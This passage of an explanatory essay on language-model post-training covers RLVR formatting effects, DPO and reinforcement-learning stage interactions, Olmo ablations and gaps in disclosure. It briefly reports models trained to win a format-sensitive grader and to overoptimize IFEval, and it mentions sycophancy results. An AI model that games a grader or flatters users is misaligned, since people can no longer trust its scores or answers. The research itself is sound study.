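Benchmark gains may also partly reflect learned formatting rather than better answers. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, rewarding answers in a particular format. When they asked for a different format, 95% of answers followed the request before training, but training lowered that share by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs. In three settings where people had checked the answers, scores from a format-sensitive grader also rose more than correctness did.

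This could distort estimates of how stages interact, as well as estimates of the total gain. If DPO and reinforcement learning each teach the expected format, all of the gain from learning it will appear in whichever stage comes first. The two stages will then look like substitutes even if their effects on reasoning are additive.

A narrow set of benchmarks can hide overoptimization too. When the Olmo team used reinforcement learning only on instruction-following prompts, IFEval scores rose while AlpacaEval scores fell, so a developer who tracked only IFEval would have missed the problem. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this, but the reward on each task was lower during training.

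The last limit is incomplete disclosure, which is worst for the most capable models. *When Data is the Algorithm* notes that most frontier developers don't reveal their preference pairs. Open projects also leave gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrained OLMo 2 models, found that the logged settings for the original reinforcement learning runs were not public. The names of those runs implied learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but the published commands used 5 × 10⁻⁷.

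Releasing the intermediate models makes up for some of this, because outsiders can measure things that the developers didn't, which is how the sycophancy results came about. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 released Olmo 3 models to trace where training makes answers more alike. Some of these models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, a combination that ordinary build-ups leave out.

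### The case for full-scale results

Small experiments that vary one or two layers cleanly may avoid these problems, but they can give precise answers about a pipeline that nobody would use. An improvement tested on a weak baseline may fix errors that a full recipe already fixes in some other way. Li's comparison of DPO and SimPO also suggested that the best algorithm for a small model may be the wrong one for a larger model.

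A removal ablation on a finished recipe also shows what a team adopting that recipe would lose by leaving out one part to save money. The team can make that decision without knowing how the parts interact. The result is less useful to a team with a different recipe, which can't tell whether the part's value depends on the others.

Laboratories can also run joint tests at full scale. The Olmo team compared four models, and its normal recipe already produces three of them: the models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The only extra model was one trained with reinforcement learning but without DPO. A full reinforcement learning run on the 7B model first took about 15 days, and the team later repeated it in six with faster software. For a laboratory that trains at this scale, finding out whether an entire stage is redundant takes only a modest amount of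 extra computing.
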